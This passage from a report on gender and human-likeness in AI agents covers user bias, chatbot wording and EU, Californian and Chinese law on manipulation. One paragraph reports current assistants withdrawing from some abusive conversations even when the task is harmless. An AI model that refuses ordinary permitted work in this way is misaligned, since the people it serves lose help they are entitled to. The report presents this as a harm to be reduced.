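Users appear to like female agents less for objecting. Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. In another study they cite, adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a male one more. A company that tests replies by how much users like them could therefore conclude that its female assistant should be meek and its male assistant firm, which is the pattern UNESCO complained about.

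The tone in which an agent objects to abuse also matters. In an experiment reported in *Empathy Is All You Need* (Chin, Molefi and Yi, 2020), people who had verbally abused an agent felt more guilt and less anger when it replied with empathy than when it avoided the subject or retaliated. Guilt might lead them to stop, but the experiment measured their feelings in the laboratory, not how they treated agents later. An agent that responds to cruelty with understanding could also reinforce the idea that women should do the same.

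Guey and colleagues found that current assistants withdraw from some abusive conversations, even when the task is harmless. Losing the assistant's help can harm a user who swears because their tax return is due in an hour. Designers could reduce that harm by having the agent object to sexual harassment and ignore ordinary swearing.

### Less human-like wording

Developers can make text chatbots, which have no voice or face to change, seem less human by training them to avoid claims of feelings, personal anecdotes and chatty fillers. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) developed an automatic measure of how human-like a text sounds and applied it to records of which answers people preferred. In many contexts, people preferred the less human-like answers. The researchers also adjusted a language model to sound less human while preserving its performance, so developers can apparently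 make this change with little technical sacrifice.

In the same study, more human-like text scored higher for warmth and closeness, and also for femininity and low status. This suggests that making a chatbot sound less human could weaken a gender stereotype too. But the researchers measured these qualities with a language model's probabilities, so the link may reflect associations the model learned from its training text rather than how users see the chatbot.

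Changing a single word probably achieves little, since *Believing Anthropomorphism* found that the word "I" mattered in only one context. Removing warmth altogether may have drawbacks, because people in Derner and colleagues' navigation experiment did better with the friendly chatbot than with the businesslike one. But the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions, and a developer could keep that feature without the friendliness.

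A study in Singapore suggests that some users would welcome a less human-like companion. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. Those who saw it as more human-like were less inclined to use it in daily life, while those who found it authentic and felt that talking to it was like talking to a friend were more inclined to.

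The headline overstates the study's findings. Everyone used the same chatbot, so nobody chose between a human-like companion and a plainer one, and people who found Ami Chat human-like may have differed from the rest in other ways. The chatbot also had many social cues, including a voice, a name, a nationality and a gender. The results are consistent with older people enjoying all these cues but disliking the feeling that a program is posing as a person.

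### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closest to prohibiting the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues call manipulation. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published guidelines on them, which Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes as non-binding. An amending law, titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's copy, came into force on 27 July 2026 and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

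As the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
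4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A gendered voice does not clearly meet the first condition, because the user hears the voice and is unaware only of its effect. The Act's introductory recitals illustrate subliminal techniques with stimuli that people cannot perceive, which suggests that an ordinary voice would not qualify. But they also mention techniques that people are not consciously aware of, or that they notice but can't resist. The Act would more easily cover a company that chose a voice because its own tests showed that customers became less careful, since that choice would be purposeful.

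The voice would then have to impair people's decisions appreciably. The laptop user who gave a low mark might still accept the answer. If they rejected it, they would lose the price of a repair, and few regulators would call that significant harm. The recitals refer to sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests, and add that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

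The lender that secretly matches its sales agents to borrowers' ethnicity is a stronger candidate. A borrower who owes €5,000 for a year pays about €1,000 more at 30 per cent interest than at 10, which could be serious for somebody on a low income. Suppose matching raises the number who accept the loan from 20 to 23 in every 1,000, as it raised sales at the online shop. About 13 per cent of the borrowers would not have accepted the loan from an unmatched agent, but nobody could identify them. The Act helps because it refers to distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person. The best evidence would be the lender's own sales tests, if an authority could obtain them.

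The online shop would probably not break this rule, since selling three extra coats per 1,000 visits does no significant harm. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. It prohibits practices that breach professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. But the shop could argue that it did not distort its average customer's behaviour, because that customer bought nothing from either agent.

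Article 5 separately bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice recording, to infer an individual's race. The ban does not cover software that guesses customers' race from their names and postcodes, although data protection law may still restrict it.

The article also covers significant harm to people other than the user, so in principle it could protect women from the effects of obedient female assistants. But a regulator would have to show that the assistant's voice led users to make harmful decisions about women, and no study of spillover comes close to showing that.

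### California and China

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025, and the final version appears to have taken effect on 15 July 2026. Both mainly address emotional dependence. The table compares the Californian law with the Chinese draft.

| | California | China (2025 draft) |
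|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally |
| Notice that it is AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | For all users |
| Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use |
| Manipulation | No general ban | Ban on "emotional traps" and similar methods of inducing unreasonable decisions |
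| Leaving | No specific rule | The service must not obstruct a user who wants to stop |

The Chinese draft would do more for the subscriber who kept paying out of guilt, at least if the service was a companion. It bans "emotional traps" whether or not the user is aware of them, so it covers open pressure that disclosure can't fix. It also forbids providers to make psychological control or dependence a design goal. Regulators might struggle to define "emotional traps", however, since a companion that says it enjoyed the conversation is also appealing to emotion.

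California's law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not apply to the one that handled the subscriber's cancellation. It also excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Where the law applies, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend entirely on a regulator.

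None of these laws covers stereotyping by users. They regulate what a company does to the user, so a user who rates a female voice lower breaks no rule. The company that chose the voice breaks none either, unless it also deceives or harms somebody in a way the laws describe. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity and gender in their services, and EU law forbids racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Either might apply to a lender that steered ethnic groups towards different terms, but neither covers how users judge a voice.

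A law could address the problem indirectly by requiring large companies to test their agents' voices and faces and publish any difference in how much users trust identical answers. Companies could test the effect of gender cheaply, because they only need to vary the voice. To test ethnic matching, they would also need to know their customers' ethnicity, which many avoid recording. Asking volunteers to state it for the test would be less intrusive than guessing it from every customer's surname.
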